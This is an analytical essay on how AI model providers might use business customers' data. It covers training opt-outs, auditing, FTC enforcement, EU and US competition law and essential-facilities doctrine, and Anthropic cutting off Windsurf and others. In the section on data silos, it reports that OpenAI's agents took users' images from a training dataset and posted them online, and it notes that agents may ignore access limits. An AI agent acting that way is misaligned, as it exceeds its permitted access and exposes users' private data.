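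Usage signals are a larger gap because they need not contain any customer text. Suppose a provider's error counts show that its model often misses liability caps in shipping contracts. The provider can hire a shipping lawyer to write 500 invented contracts, test the next model on them, and train it until it does better. It would then have learned from its customers' failed requests without breaching the opt-out. Cloud companies openly reserve the right to learn this way. ConductAtlas quotes Google as stating that it evaluates "Service Data" to improve its cloud services. Google uses that term for information about how customers use the cloud, as distinct from the content they put there.

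Providers' employees also take away some knowledge of a customer's business. Providers send engineers to large customers to connect models to the customers' systems, and an engineer who spends six months at an insurer learns how it assesses claims and which parts of the work a model can take over. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protected any information that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, so the engineer could not hand over the insurer's pricing rules. But a contract cannot easily prevent the experience from making the engineer better at designing the provider's next insurance product. The law generally lets workers carry general skills from one job to another, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

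### Can a customer check?

Customers mostly cannot check whether a provider honors a training opt-out. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) lets customers audit it at most once a year, at their own expense and only to the extent that data protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. The addendum also covers only personal data, so it would apply to a client's name in a contract but not to a law firm's list of acceptable clauses. Standard security audits examine whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, and are unlikely to trace which records went into a particular training run.

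A firm can crudely test whether a provider has trained on its data by putting a distinctive invented clause into many of its prompts and, a year later, asking a new model to complete it. If the model recited the clause, that would be strong evidence of training, but a failure to recite it would show very little, because models do not memorise most of their training data and may learn the general pattern without the exact words. The test cannot detect learning from failure rates.

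Outsiders can detect even small changes in a provider's wording. In 2026, ConductAtlas noticed that OpenAI had changed a statement that workspace administrators "control" retention to say that they "can control" it, which was probably a trivial change. Nobody outside OpenAI can observe what the company does with the data as precisely, so Dinneen and Vagle support existing proposals for disclosure of training data and outside audits. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to document their training for regulators, although a regulator would still have to ask the right question about business data.

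### If a provider breaks its promise

A customer that did find evidence could sue for breach of contract. OpenAI's May 2025 terms required private arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions, so each customer had to bring its own claim. They also capped damages at the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. A law firm that spent $200,000 a year could recover at most $200,000 for a careless leak, even if the lost know-how was worth far more. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a provider that deliberately trained on customers' files would face greater liability. That weakens Dinneen and Vagle's suggestion that a calculating provider might decide that a breach was worth the damages, though such a provider would also consider how unlikely it was to be caught.

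Under trade secret law, a court could grant an injunction as well as damages. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it. Information sent to a model provider can remain a trade secret if the contract imposes confidentiality, as OpenAI's did. A firm that switched on data sharing would have a much weaker claim, because OpenAI tells customers not to share confidential or proprietary material that way.

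Dinneen and Vagle identify a harder problem, which is that a claimant must specify the secret. A formula or a customer list easily meets this requirement, but much of what a provider could learn from millions of prompts is more diffuse, such as how experienced lawyers usually respond when the other side rejects a clause. Even if a court found misuse, it could not simply order the provider to remove one fact from a model's parameters, because methods for doing this are still unreliable. It would be more likely to award royalties than to order the provider to delete the whole model.

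The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, may also help customers. In January 2024 its staff warned companies selling access to AI models that breaking a promise about customers' data could violate the law, wherever they had made it. The staff noted that these companies can infer a business customer's size and growth from its API traffic, and that misusing such information could harm competition. In February 2024 they added that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using data for AI training and reveal this only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms. Anthropic's prominent request for a choice in 2025 is fairly close to what the staff asked for in that second warning.

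The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to destroy face-recognition algorithms developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Both companies settled, so no court tested the remedy. The systems they gave up were also fairly small and specialised, whereas a frontier model costs vastly more and serves millions of people, and one customer's files would be a tiny part of its training data. An order to withdraw a specialised version, or to retrain from a copy saved before the model was trained on those files, seems more realistic than an order to delete the whole model.

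The FTC's current position is less certain. The 2024 warnings were non-binding staff guidance, and the agency's leadership changed in January 2025. In December 2025 the Commission cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation. But that case concerned what users might do with a product, whereas a provider that trains on data it promised not to use has itself deceived its customers. The FTC continued to pursue AI companies for deception in 2025, including Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector. The agency would probably still act on a plainly broken promise, but it seems much less likely to demand that a leading American company delete its model.

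### When a competitor opts in

A training opt-out protects only the customer's own data, even if the provider honours it fully. *Too Much Data* (Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses the resulting problem. In its model, a person who shares data with a platform also reveals something about people who resemble her. Once others have revealed most of what the platform wants to know about her, she loses little by sharing too, so she accepts a low price. The price of data falls, and people share more than is good for them as a group.

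A simplified version with two law firms shows the size of the effect. Let ρ be the correlation between the firms' know-how, and suppose that a firm that opts in reveals all of its own. If the first firm opts in, the provider learns a share ρ² of what it did not know about the second. By refusing, the second firm protects only

1 − ρ².

If ρ is 0.9, that is 19%. Suppose each firm values its secrecy at $1 million. A firm that expects the other to opt in should accept anything above $190,000 for its data. If both firms expect this and accept, the provider pays little more than $380,000 in total, and the firms lose secrecy worth $2 million. They could avoid this if each trusted the other to refuse, but competitors have few ways to commit to refusing, and an agreement not to deal with a supplier on certain terms could itself raise competition law questions.

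OpenAI gives some API customers free usage and discounts in return for their data. Eligible customers that share their traffic get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts on lower usage tiers. OpenAI also runs up to seven free evaluations a week for customers who share the results, and gives discounts on some customised models. Where US privacy law applies, its data processing addendum rules out giving customers anything of value for personal data, so the offer seems to suit only traffic that contains none. Customers with Enterprise plans or zero data retention cannot share ordinary prompts and outputs. Those who can are likely to include many small software companies, whose traffic may contain their own clients' work. OpenAI makes them confirm that they have permission to share it, but a law firm that buys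 from such a company would have to ask whether it has turned sharing on.

The comparison with *Too Much Data* has limits. The paper is about personal privacy, where a leak is simply a loss, but a firm that refuses to share its data still benefits when its competitors' data improve the model. The opt-out also protects the firm's unusual knowledge, such as a strategy that nobody else has thought of, though it does little to protect the standard practice of the trade. Standard practice gives no law firm an edge over another, but it may be exactly what a provider needs to sell legal services itself. However, a provider could learn much of it from textbooks or by hiring lawyers, in which case the firms have less to lose than the $2 million in the example.

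### Should the law require an opt-in?

Dinneen and Vagle suggest that regulators could bar providers from exploiting information derived from a customer's AI use without express consent. They cite as a precedent American telecommunications law, which bars a phone company from using what it learns from carrying customers' traffic to market its other businesses unless the customers agree. A similar rule for AI would prevent a provider from changing the default once its customers had become dependent on it. It would also protect small firms that accept standard terms without negotiating. Their rule would cover derived information as well as the prompts and files themselves, whereas current contracts do not clearly cover derived information.

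Competition arguably already provides an opt-in for businesses. The leading providers all adopted one without being legally required to, and they use data terms to win customers from each other. Forlini reported that OpenAI saw an opportunity after Anthropic's retention change, and publicly repeated its own offer of zero data retention. Some customers responded to the dispute by looking at open-weight models. A provider that began training on its customers' contracts in 2026 would probably lose many customers quickly.

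This is good evidence about the present, but it is as much an argument for a legal default as against one. Businesses get better terms than consumers because they can leave. If one model became much better than the rest, or if switching became very expensive, that advantage would shrink. A law that only repeated the current default for prompts and files would burden providers very little while competition lasts.

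An opt-in law would still give customers little protection from a provider with substantial market power, because the provider could make consent a condition of access or offer a discount that few firms could refuse. The law would also have to require the provider to offer customers who refuse consent the same model on the same terms. An opt-in law would not solve the problem described in *Too Much Data* either, because firms that consent would still reveal what they have in common with firms that do not. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make matters worse.

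Extending the law to usage signals would have greater drawbacks. A provider has to count failed requests to keep its service running, and customers benefit when it fixes the problems it finds. Requiring consent for each such use would hamper ordinary maintenance, and it might hurt newcomers more than market leaders because newcomers have the most to learn. Dinneen and Vagle themselves warn that early regulation could stifle useful innovation.

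They also propose a smaller measure to strengthen bargaining directly, a safe harbour in antitrust law that would let companies show each other their data protection clauses without fear of being accused of collusion. Providers know which customers have negotiated strong protections, but other customers do not, and providers have tended to offer better terms once someone else's become known. Congress did something comparable in 1984, when it reduced the antitrust risk for companies that carried out research together. The safe harbour would most help mid-sized firms, which are large enough to negotiate but may not know what to ask for.

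## Is it illegal for a provider to use customers' data to compete with them?

In Europe, a dominant provider that uses customers' data to compete with them could break competition law even if it complies with its contracts. No competition authority appears to have brought such a case against a model provider. The closest precedent involves Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself.

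### The Amazon Marketplace case

The European Commission began investigating Amazon in July 2019 and sent it formal charges in November 2020. The decision that ended the case, *Cases AT.40462* (2022), describes how sellers' data reached Amazon's retail business. Amazon could see every seller's sales, prices, refunds and page views in real time, while each seller could see only its own. The Commission called this difference the "data delta", which excluded anything sellers could find out for themselves, such as Amazon's published best-seller lists. Amazon's retail software used the private data to decide which products to start or stop selling, what to charge and how much to stock. Amazon's recruiters also persuaded hundreds of successful sellers a year, on each national site, to become its suppliers and stop selling there directly.

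Amazon's standard terms gave it broad rights over sellers' information, so it could use that information to compete with them without breaching a contract. Its software typically used totals for a product or category rather than one seller's records. The European Commission still objected, because the totals came from competitors' private data. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider's usage signals, such as failure counts, which training opt-outs do not cover.

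In the Commission's preliminary view, Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in Germany and France. Its share had been at least 50% since 2016 and at least 60% since 2019. A retailer normally risks its own money to find out whether a new product will sell. Amazon could let independent sellers take that risk and then enter where their data showed high demand. The Commission considered that this was not competition on the merits and extended Amazon's power from the marketplace into retail.

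In categories such as laptops and household appliances, Amazon typically offered 2 to 15% of the products but made 50 to 90% of the sales. Sellers also tended to leave when Amazon entered. This evidence fits the theory, but the figures might look similar if Amazon had simply stocked the best-sellers anyone could see on its site and delivered them faster. The Commission did not estimate how much of Amazon's success was due to the data.

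No court tested the theory either. Amazon disputed it but offered commitments, and in December 2022 the Commission made them binding without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law or had a good justification. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data, or data derived from their activity, in its competing retail business. The promise applies to employees and automated systems and covers aggregated and anonymised data. During the consultation, some respondents wanted Amazon to separate the datasets technically, but the Commission concluded that Amazon should monitor access to them instead.

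An independent trustee checks Amazon's compliance, and sellers can complain through a central channel. If Amazon breaks the commitments, the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving that it broke competition law. The data commitment lasts five years, so it should expire around the end of 2027. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a similar case in July 2022, according to its *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*, and accepted a similar promise in 2023.

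### The two Facebook cases

In November 2024 the Commission fined Meta €798 million over Facebook Marketplace, its classified-ads service. The Commission objected to Meta tying Marketplace to the Facebook social network. It also objected to the terms Meta imposed on rival classified-ads services that advertised on Facebook and Instagram, because the terms let Meta use data from those ads to benefit Marketplace. Meta denied using the data this way and said it would appeal. In Britain, it had already promised in 2023 to let competing advertisers opt out of such use.

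Unlike the Amazon case, this one ended in a finding of abuse. The Commission also treated the terms as unfair. If the EU courts accept that approach, an authority might be able to object to a contract that allows a provider to use customers' data against them, without having to show that the data reached the provider's product team.

The German case against Facebook concerned individual users. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, barred Facebook from combining users' Facebook data with their data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users freely agreed. Facebook challenged the order, and a German court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a competition authority could consider breaches of data protection law. In July 2023 the Court held that it could, where this was necessary to establish an abuse of dominance (case C-252/21). The authority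 must cooperate with data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions.

The Court also held that users of a dominant service can validly consent to uses of their data, but the company must prove that they did so freely. Users must be able to refuse uses that are not necessary for the service and still get an equivalent service, if need be for an appropriate fee. Meta later gave users more control over how it combines their data and withdrew its appeal in Germany, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024.

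The judgment gives business customers limited direct help, because data protection law covers information about people, and much of what a legal-software company wants to keep from its provider is know-how. But the Court's reasoning about consent could also apply to unfair terms for businesses, since a company that cannot do without a service cannot realistically refuse its terms.

### Google's use of other people's content

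The European Commission is now examining that kind of dependence in AI. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* announced the case in December 2025. One part concerns news sites and other web publishers, whose articles Google uses to generate answers in its search features AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission suspects that publishers cannot refuse this without losing access to Google Search, which brings them many of their readers. The other part concerns YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google train AI models on their videos without payment, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on them.

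The YouTube part is the closer parallel to customer data. A dominant model provider would be doing something very similar if it demanded the right to train on every client file and forbade customers to give rival developers the same material. The leading providers do not currently demand this of businesses, so a decision against Google would mainly deter them from starting.

The publishers' part of the case shows why a right to refuse may be worth little. Google announced an opt-out in June 2026, the day the British regulator ordered it to offer one. Publishers who use it are supposed to keep their ordinary search rankings. They may still lose visibility in the part of the results page that users increasingly see first, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. The Commission asked publishers in July whether they would use the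 opt-out, and their answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

The EU case remains open and has no legal deadline. Five French publishing groups added a complaint in October (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission also faces a political risk, since such cases could antagonise the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

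Turkey's competition authority has moved faster. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it adopted an interim order on 8 October that lets news publishers refuse AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. Google must also treat publishers equally and reflect the economic value of their content. The authority announced no deadline or technical method, and it has not yet decided whether Google broke the law.

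Even a clear ruling against Google would be an imperfect guide to cases about AI model providers. Publishers depend on Google because their readers search there, and they cannot move those readers to another search engine. But a legal-software company can switch models without asking its clients to change anything.

### What US law would require

Section 2 of the Sherman Act is much harder to use against a provider. Monopolisation requires monopoly power and exclusionary conduct. For attempted monopolisation, the Supreme Court held in *Spectrum Sports* (1993) that a claimant must show exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. If a firm uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another, *Trinko* (2004) requires a dangerous probability that it will monopolise the second market too. The advantage alone, which was the Commission's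 theory against Amazon, is not enough. A provider would therefore have to come close to monopolising legal software to be liable.

American courts also accept that one part of a company may benefit from another. In *Berkey Photo* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Kodak, which dominated photographic film, did not have to warn rival camera makers before launching a new camera and film together, reasoning that large integrated firms may enjoy the benefits of integration. A provider would argue that knowing how customers use its model is one of those benefits. The customer's best answer is that Kodak relied on its own research, whereas the provider used information that a competitor had given it for another purpose.

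Brookings is also pessimistic about existing antitrust law. It favours a new ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one. Such a ban would do more to protect a legal-software company's access to the model than to protect the company's data.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that the Sherman Act does not reach. The FTC would not necessarily have to prove monopoly power, but courts have set limits. In *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court required at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A provider that wanted to build a better legal product would have such a reason. Private companies cannot sue under Section 5, so a legal-software company would have to persuade the FTC to act.

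Section 5 also gives the FTC power over unfair or deceptive practices, including broken promises about data. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under this part of the law (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). The inquiry seems to be mainly about harm to consumers.

In January 2025, FTC staff reported on a related problem in the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about AI developers that others cannot get. Here the model provider is the one at risk, because its cloud supplier also develops AI models and could use the information to compete with it. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman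 days later, dissented from part of the report. The report shows that the FTC understands the problem, but it creates no precedent.

### A provider copies a legal-software company

Suppose a provider receives 60% of business spending on AI models in Europe. A legal-software company sends it two million contract-review requests a month. The provider does not train on these requests, but its product managers can see the company's volumes, the types of contract involved and the tasks on which the model often fails. They build a contract-review product that handles those tasks better and sell it at half the company's price. Within a year the company has lost 30% of its clients, and it complains to the European Commission.

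A 60% market share would normally be evidence of dominance, and Amazon's position was stronger than that figure suggests because it had kept its lead for years, no rival was comparable in size, and most of its sellers were small. The legal-software company, by contrast, can send its requests to another provider. Brookings argues that the leading models are similar enough to make switching realistic, and that customers can also use cheap Chinese open-weight models. The Commission would have to show that switching is harder than it looks, perhaps because the company has spent two years adapting its software to one model.

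German law may offer a way around this problem because it protects firms that depend on a supplier and have no reasonable alternative, even if the supplier is not dominant in the market as a whole. EU law allows member states to keep such stricter national rules. The company would still have to prove that it could not reasonably switch suppliers.

The conduct is easier to challenge because the product managers used non-public information about a company they were about to compete with, and the Amazon case suggests that a permissive contract would not excuse this. Investigators would look for access logs and planning documents that mention the company's figures. The case against the provider would be weaker if the managers had seen only totals for thousands of customers. The Commission objected to Amazon's use of totals, but no court has confirmed that view, and suppliers in most industries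 know what their customers buy and which uses are growing. Cutting the company off as well would raise the separate question of refusal to supply.

To prove an effect, the Commission would have to show that the provider's use of the data was capable of restricting competition, and it could do so before the company failed. Showing that the new product took clients would not be enough, because the lower price may explain the loss and the provider might have entered the legal market without the data. Google and Microsoft have entered it too, and its promise was public knowledge. If the provider would have launched the same product six months later without the private data, and the product earns $5 million a month, the data produced a head start worth $30 million in sales. The provider would have earned the later revenue anyway. A head start can decide a market in which customers rarely switch,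 so the Commission would need evidence that law firms rarely switch.

Law firms also gain from a product that costs half as much. The Commission would have to argue that these firms lose later because the fear of imitation discourages investment, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. This is plausible but hard to prove in a market that still attracts so much investment.

The provider would also argue that its conduct was justified. In *Post Danmark* the Court of Justice accepted that efficiencies can justify a dominant firm's conduct if they outweigh the harm and could not be achieved without it, and if the conduct leaves effective competition in place. To run its service, a provider has to record failed requests. That explains why its engineers saw the figures, but not why the managers of a competing product did. The provider could easily have kept the figures from them.

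Dominance is the weakest part of the case today. It would be easier to prove if one provider pulled far ahead of the others, but the link between the data and the lost clients would still be doubtful. In the US, the complaint would probably fail earlier. American judges might not accept a 60% market share as monopoly power, and the provider would be nowhere near a monopoly in legal software. The company would have a much better chance if the provider had promised not to use the company's data this way.

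### Can a provider keep the data apart?

If such a case succeeded, the obvious remedy would be a data silo, a rule that bars one part of a business from using data gathered in another. Article 6(2) of the DMA already imposes a version of this on gatekeepers. The US Justice Department also required a silo when Google bought ITA Software in 2011. Google had to build a firewall around confidential information from ITA's customers, which included competing travel sites. Amazon's commitments could serve as a model for AI, though each part would be harder to apply.

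| What Amazon promised | Equivalent for a model provider | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No use of sellers' private data in its retail business | No use of API customers' data to plan or build a legal product | Fixing the model for customers also improves the provider's own product |
| The ban includes aggregated and anonymised data | The ban includes task counts and failure rates | Many teams need these figures to run the service |
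| The ban binds employees and automated systems | The ban binds employees and AI agents | Agents may have wide access and ignore limits |
| A trustee supervises compliance | A trustee checks access logs and lists of training data | Logs do not show what a model has learned |

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from a training dataset and posted them on outside websites at least 53 times, according to Deutscher. A silo would be weak if it relied on instructions to agents without technical limits on what they can open.

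A provider cannot separately restrict access to what a model has learned from customer data, as it could with a database, because the model uses the same parameters for other work. If a provider trained its general model on a legal-software company's corrections, the provider's own legal product would benefit whenever it used that model, even if no employee opened the company's files.

A silo therefore works best if the provider applies it before training. This is feasible for most business content, which providers already exclude from training by default. For data that customers have agreed to share, a provider could train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model behaves, and leave it out of its own legal product. This would keep the data's influence separate, and the provider could delete the adapter later. But the general model would learn nothing from the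 data, which removes much of the provider's reason for collecting it.

If the provider has already trained its general model on the data, equal access may help more than separation. The provider would have to sell the legal-software company the same model that its own legal-product team uses, on the same day and at an equivalent price. Both products would then benefit from the company's corrections, and a silo could still keep usage figures away from the provider's product managers. But the company would not regain exclusive use of its know-how, because its other competitors could buy the improved model too.

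## Could customer data or model access be an essential facility?

Equal access to a model helps a legal-software company only if the provider must supply that company. Competition law normally lets a firm choose its customers, even if the firm is dominant and the buyer it turns away is a rival. A refusal to supply, called a refusal to deal, breaks the law only in narrow circumstances. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a court or authority can order a dominant firm to share an input that rivals cannot do without and cannot reproduce.

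The doctrine could support two claims in AI. A new model maker might demand the leading provider's store of customer prompts and corrections to train on. A legal-software company might demand to keep buying access to the model after the provider has cut the company off.

### How American courts narrowed the doctrine

The doctrine goes back to *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railroads had bought up the bridges, ferry and terminals at St Louis, and other lines could not practically enter the city without using them. The Supreme Court made the group choose between admitting other railroads on reasonable terms and breaking up. But the defendants were competitors acting together, and courts treat that more severely than one firm acting alone.

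A federal appeals court set out the usual American test for the doctrine in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed to connect them to AT&T's local networks, because nobody could afford to wire every home a second time. The court required MCI to show that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had denied the competitor its use, and that sharing was feasible.

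*Aspen Skiing* (1985) concerned a company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen. For years it had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the pass and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The rival's market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up profitable sales without a convincing business reason. The Court did not rely on the essential facilities doctrine.

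In *Trinko* (2004) the Court put *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A statute required the telephone company Verizon to share its network, and a customer of a competing company claimed that Verizon's poor service to that competitor also broke antitrust law. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, and that judges are bad at setting prices and terms. On the essential facilities doctrine, the Court found "no need either to recognize it or to repudiate it here". Lower courts can still apply the *MCI* test, but without the Supreme Court's endorsement.

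For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important rulings are those of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), it read *Aspen Skiing* narrowly. Under that reading, a monopolist's refusal to deal is unlawful only if it ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, its only conceivable reason was to profit later from excluding a competitor, and it still sells the product to similar customers.

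### How the EU courts loosened it

In *Magill* (1995), an early European case, broadcasters in Ireland and Northern Ireland let newspapers print daily programme listings free of charge, but each kept the weekly listings for its own magazine. The publisher Magill wanted to sell one weekly guide to all the channels, and the broadcasters refused to license their listings. The Court of Justice upheld an order requiring them to do so, because nobody else had the information and the refusal prevented the sale of a product that viewers wanted.

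*Bronner* (1998) set the strict test. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted Mediaprint, the country's largest newspaper group, to deliver it to subscribers' homes. The Court held that he would have to show that the delivery network was indispensable to his business, that a refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, and that Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing. He failed because he could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if these served his readers less well.

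*IMS Health* (2004) is closer to the situation of AI customers because it concerned customers who had adapted to one supplier. IMS reported German medicine sales using a map of 1,860 zones, which drug companies had helped to design and had built into their own systems. The Court held that this dependence counted towards showing that the map was indispensable. But a rival could get a licence only if it meant to offer something new, rather than duplicate what IMS already sold. In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's General Court relaxed that condition. It upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose the information that competing server software needed to work with Windows, reasoning that Microsoft's refusal held back technical development.

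The largest change came in February 2025 with the *Android Auto* judgment (case C-233/23). The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen, and Google refused. Enel could sell its service without Android Auto, so its claim would probably have failed under *Bronner*. According to the Court of Justice's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), such a refusal can still be abusive if the dominant firm developed the platform intending third parties to use it and the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. The reasoning is that an order to deal intrudes less on a firm that always planned to deal with outsiders, and does less to weaken its incentive to invest.

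Google could still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to enable the connection within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment where the circumstances justified it. The Italian court that had referred the case then confirmed the competition authority's decision against Google, which carried a fine of more than €102 million. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* reports that the court relied partly on an internal document suggesting that Google had refused as a matter of policy rather than for security reasons.

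Lawyers disagree about how much of *Bronner* survives. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition law scholar, argues in Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (II)* (2025) that the strict test now protects only firms that have not opened the asset to outsiders for any purpose. On that reading, Magill would not have had to prove indispensability, because the broadcasters already licensed their listings to newspapers. Bronner himself would probably not have had to prove it either, according to a later paper by Ibáñez Colomo reported by PYMNTS, because Mediaprint already delivered one newspaper it did not publish. *A Landmark Judgment* accepts that the change is large and would limit it to digital platforms, because applying it to every industry could discourage investment.

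### The two claims under the American test

| What *MCI* requires | Store of customer data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Each provider has its own store | The largest provider has 55% of enterprise API spending on Menlo Ventures' figures, probably too little |
| A competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | A newcomer can win customers or pay experts to write examples, though slowly | A legal-software company cannot build a frontier model, but it can buy another or run an open-weight one |
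| The monopolist denies access | No leading provider offers business customers' records to rivals | Anthropic has cut off several companies |
| Sharing is feasible | Copying files is easy, but it would breach promises of confidentiality | The provider already sells access to many customers |

The claim to customer data would almost certainly fail. No provider has sold its business customers' records to rivals, so a newcomer could not point to past dealings, as the rival ski company did in *Aspen Skiing*. Google's duty in the US to share some of its search data is a remedy for other unlawful conduct, so it does not help the newcomer. The claim to model access is stronger on feasibility and past dealings, but there is still no monopolist to bring it against.

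### Why customer data probably faces *Bronner*

In the EU, the outcome depends on why the provider built up the data and who else it has allowed to use it. A provider keeps corrections and failure records to run and improve its own service, not as a product for others. *Bronner* therefore probably applies, which means that access must be indispensable.

A rival could reply that the records are part of the API, which is open to everyone. Lexxion's *Online platforms and the essential facility doctrine* distinguishes between data as the facility itself and access to data as one of the terms on which a business uses a platform. A legal-software company that wants the records of its own requests is arguing about the terms of a service it already buys. A new model maker that wants everyone's records is asking for the data as a facility, and the API's openness should not help it much.

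The rival might also look for evidence that the provider has already shared the data. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers excluded business data. If Ibáñez Colomo is right that opening an asset for one use removes *Bronner*'s protection for all uses, a similar project that included business data could expose a dominant provider to claims from competitors. A court might well distinguish academics from commercial users, but a cautious legal department could still decide that it is safest to share the data with nobody, which would be a loss for research.

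Under *Bronner* itself, the newcomer's small size would not help its case. Bronner's newspaper had 3.6% of Austrian circulation, and he argued that he could not afford his own delivery network. The Court said he would have to show that a second network was uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. A model maker with 1% of the market would likewise have to show that even a provider as large as the leader could not gather a similar store of customer data. The presence of several large providers is strong evidence that such a provider could.

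The newcomer would also struggle to show that a refusal would eliminate all competition from it, since OpenAI and Anthropic entered without a rival's records. If *IMS Health* applied because of the provider's rights in the data, the newcomer would need to offer a new product, and a general-purpose model that does the same work as the leader's might not count as one. The claim would be more plausible if, for example, one provider served nearly all hospitals and its records were the only evidence of how models fail on rare diseases. The newcomer would still have to overcome the hospitals' duty of confidentiality.

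### Should a dominant provider have to share the data anyway?

The most common objection to compelled sharing is that rivals have substitutes, such as licensed or artificial data. Stucke and Ezrachi reply in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that limited access to relevant and timely data may hold back entry and expansion. Their argument concerns personal data and the large digital platforms, but it also applies to records of real work, which lose value as models change. It shows that a substitute can be much worse than the original. This is a good reason for new legislation, but it does not satisfy *Bronner*, under which even an inferior alternative defeats an essential facility claim.

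Ownership is a harder problem because a model provider holds contracts and source code that belong to its customers, whereas Mediaprint owned its delivery network and the broadcasters owned their listings. An order to hand over this material would expose secrets that a law firm has a professional duty to protect, possibly to a model maker that also serves the firm's opponents. A court could limit the order to customers who consent, or require the provider to remove identifying details. But the unusual cases are both the most useful for training and the easiest to recognise. A contract for the sale of a particular nuclear power station remains recognisable without the names, and removing enough to hide the deal may leave little that a rival could learn from.

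The effect on investment depends on what the data cost to collect. Let V be the value of the store to a provider that keeps it to itself, L the value it loses when rivals use it too, F the fee that rivals pay, and C the extra cost of collecting the data. The provider has reason to go on collecting if

V − L + F > C.

Suppose V is $100 million and L is $50 million. If the records are a by-product of serving customers and cost $10 million to keep and organise, the provider will collect them even if rivals pay nothing. If it gives customers $70 million in discounts to obtain their data, it will stop unless rivals pay a fee of more than $20 million. The objection is therefore weak for error logs and strong for data that the provider buys. Someone would have to set the fee without knowing V or L, a kind of task that the Supreme Court in *Trinko* thought unsuitable for judges.

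Sharing also gives a newcomer less reason to attract customers with unusual needs, since it can buy the leader's records of them. Still, an order that did not reduce data collection could improve several models at little extra cost. Customers could achieve much of this benefit without an order by giving their own records to a second provider.

### The companies that Anthropic cut off

Model providers have already refused access to their models. The best-documented case concerns Windsurf, a programming tool that ran largely on Claude. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reconstructs the events. On 5 May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf announced that Anthropic was ending the tool's direct access to Claude models, with about five days' notice. Some users left for competing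 tools.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told an interviewer that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf's sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf in July. By November, Windsurf was offering Anthropic's models again.

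Brookings suspects that Anthropic also wanted to help Claude Code, then a new competitor to Windsurf. That motive may have played a part, but Windsurf regained access to Claude after Cognition bought it, even though it still competed with Claude Code. This suggests that Windsurf's expected owner mattered more than its product.

By early August 2025 Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped Elon Musk's xAI, a customer of Cursor, from using Claude through Cursor, but continued to supply Cursor. According to Brookings, xAI had used Cursor to help train and test its own model.

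The providers' contracts restrict customers from using their services or outputs to compete with them. Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Google bars developers from using its services to "develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI bars the use of its outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

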